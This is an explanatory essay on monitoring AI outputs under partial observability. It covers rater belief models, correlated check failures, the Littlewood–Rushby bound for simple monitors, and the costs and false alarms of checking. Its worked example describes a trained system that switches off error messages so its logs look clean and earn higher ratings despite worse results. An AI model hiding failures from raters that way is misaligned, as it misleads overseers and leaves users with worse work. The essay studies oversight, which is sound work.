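People who rate a model's work often can't see all of it. Lang and co-authors (2024) analysed the effects of training a system on ratings from such people. They assumed that a rater forms beliefs about the unseen part and gives the score the work would deserve on average, given those beliefs.

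Suppose a system installs software, and a rater sees only the log of error messages. If the system leaves the messages on, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time and any failure appears in the log. If it switches them off, it succeeds only 50 per cent of the time, but the log is always clean. From past experience, the rater thinks a clean log means a 90 per cent chance of success, so the rater gives a clean log a score of 0.9 and a log with errors a score of 0.

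| | Messages on | Messages off |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Rater's overestimate of failures | 0 | 0.45 |
| Rater's underestimate of successes | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| **Average rating** | **0.54** | **0.90** |

In each column, the average rating is the true success rate plus the overestimate minus the underestimate. Training on the ratings will therefore favour switching the messages off, even though that makes the system worse.

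Lang and co-authors use the same identity to prove a general result for cases where the truly best behaviour differs from the highest-rated one and neither is best by both standards. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the highest-rated one raises the average rating but can't raise the true value. The rater must therefore overestimate the system's work more, underestimate it less, or both. More overestimation is harmful. Less underestimation may mean that the rater is better informed, but it can also be wasteful, as when a child vacuums only the rooms that the parents are in.

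Correcting the rater's belief about clean logs would not solve the problem in this example, because whatever score a clean log gets, switching the messages off gets that score every time, while leaving them on gets it only 60 per cent of the time. The rater would also have to know whether the messages were on. A clean log would then deserve a score of 1 with the messages on and 0.5 with them off, and the average ratings would match the true success rates of 0.60 and 0.50. Lang and co-authors suggest that developers could model what raters believe and correct for it. However, the model would have to be accurate, and even with a perfect one, developers couldn't tell apart two outcomes that look the same to the rater unless they had other information that distinguished them.

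Even unlimited time wouldn't help this rater, because the log lacks the missing information. Other raters have all the information but too little time to use it. Wen and co-authors (2024) found that people working under time limits approved more wrong answers from models after training on human feedback than before it. An informationally independent monitor can therefore still perform badly, and training the model on the monitor's verdicts can worsen the monitor's performance.

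### When two checks fail together

It is tempting to make up for an imperfect monitor by adding another. Suppose two checks each let through 1 per cent of wrong answers. If their failures are independent, both will miss a wrong answer with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If the failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

0.01² + ρ × 0.01 × 0.99

| Correlation (ρ) | Wrong answers that pass both checks, per million |
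|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,090 |
| 0.5 | 5,050 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 lets through almost 11 times as many errors as independence would. With perfect correlation, the additional check adds nothing.

Two checks can have correlated failures without having anything in common, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose that 2 per cent of wrong answers are subtle, and that each check misses half of these and nothing else. Each check then misses 1 per cent of all wrong answers. If the checks fail independently on the subtle errors, both miss a quarter of them, or 0.5 per cent of all wrong answers. That is 50 times the 0.01 per cent that both would miss if their failures were independent across all wrong answers.

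Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program separately, and ran each version on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Kim and co-authors' results suggest that separately developed language models also make correlated errors.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) found a way to justify multiplying two small probabilities without assuming that two unreliable checks fail independently. They consider a complex system together with a monitor so simple that it may be *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail at its task. Let a be the probability that the complex system fails in a randomly chosen case, and b the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Then

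probability that both fail ≤ a × b

The proof pessimistically assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every system failure. An undetected failure then requires both an imperfect monitor and a system failure. Whether the monitor is imperfect doesn't vary from case to case, so choosing a case at random gives no information about it, and the probability of an undetected failure is the product of the two probabilities.

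If a model is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and there is a 1 per cent chance that its monitor is imperfect, the probability of an undetected error is at most one in 10,000. Two independent checks would give the same number, but here it is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99 per cent chance that no error will ever get through, and a 1 per cent chance that as many as one answer in 100 will be an undetected error.

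Nobody knows a and b exactly, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that uncertainty about one may be linked to uncertainty about the other. For example, engineers who misunderstood what the system was supposed to do may have built the same misunderstanding into the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby give a more cautious bound for such cases.

The result favours simple monitors. One can reasonably argue that a proof-checking kernel, or a program that confirms a common divisor, is probably perfect. The same claim would not be credible for a second language model with billions of parameters.

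### Who checks the monitor

Our trust in a monitor also generalises from finite evidence. A laboratory tests a thermometer at a few temperatures and then trusts it at others, and a proof-checking kernel that has never accepted a false proof might still accept one. If such trust always required an external monitor, each monitor would need another, without end.

The critics can reply that a good monitor relies on narrower and better-tested assumptions than a model does. A thermometer depends on how a liquid expands, while a general-purpose model depends on assumptions about every subject that people ask about. This reply is sensible, but it changes the conclusion. The test becomes how well a system's assumptions are supported, and being outside the model helps only if it brings better support.

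People often trust things because of their track record. Most people who own a watch can't explain how it works and don't check it against another clock each time they read it. Kallay and Gehrman's standard for trusting a model requires knowing whether and how each output is justified. That standard would also seem to rule out trusting the watch.

Monitoring also has costs. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's answers are wrong, each error costs the user £5, and a check that would catch every error costs 50p. Checking every answer then costs 50p per answer to prevent an average loss of 10p. If each error costs £1,000 instead, the average loss is £20 per answer and the check is worth paying for. It would therefore be hard to justify requiring the same monitoring for party invitations as for drug doses.

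False alarms add to the work a monitor creates. If 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, a monitor that flags 99 per cent of wrong answers and 1 per cent of right ones will flag 99 wrong answers and 99 right ones, so half of its warnings will be mistaken. Only one of the 9,802 answers it lets through will be wrong, but somebody has to deal with the 198 it flagged.

A track record still depends on outside information, because someone had to find out which of the model's past answers were right. Some errors show up in use, as when a program doesn't run or a recipe fails. Others, such as a wrong date in a school essay, may never be noticed, and then years of apparently successful use are weak evidence of accuracy. In such cases, someone has to check a sample of the answers, though not all of them, against an independent source, and repeat the check when the model or the questions change.
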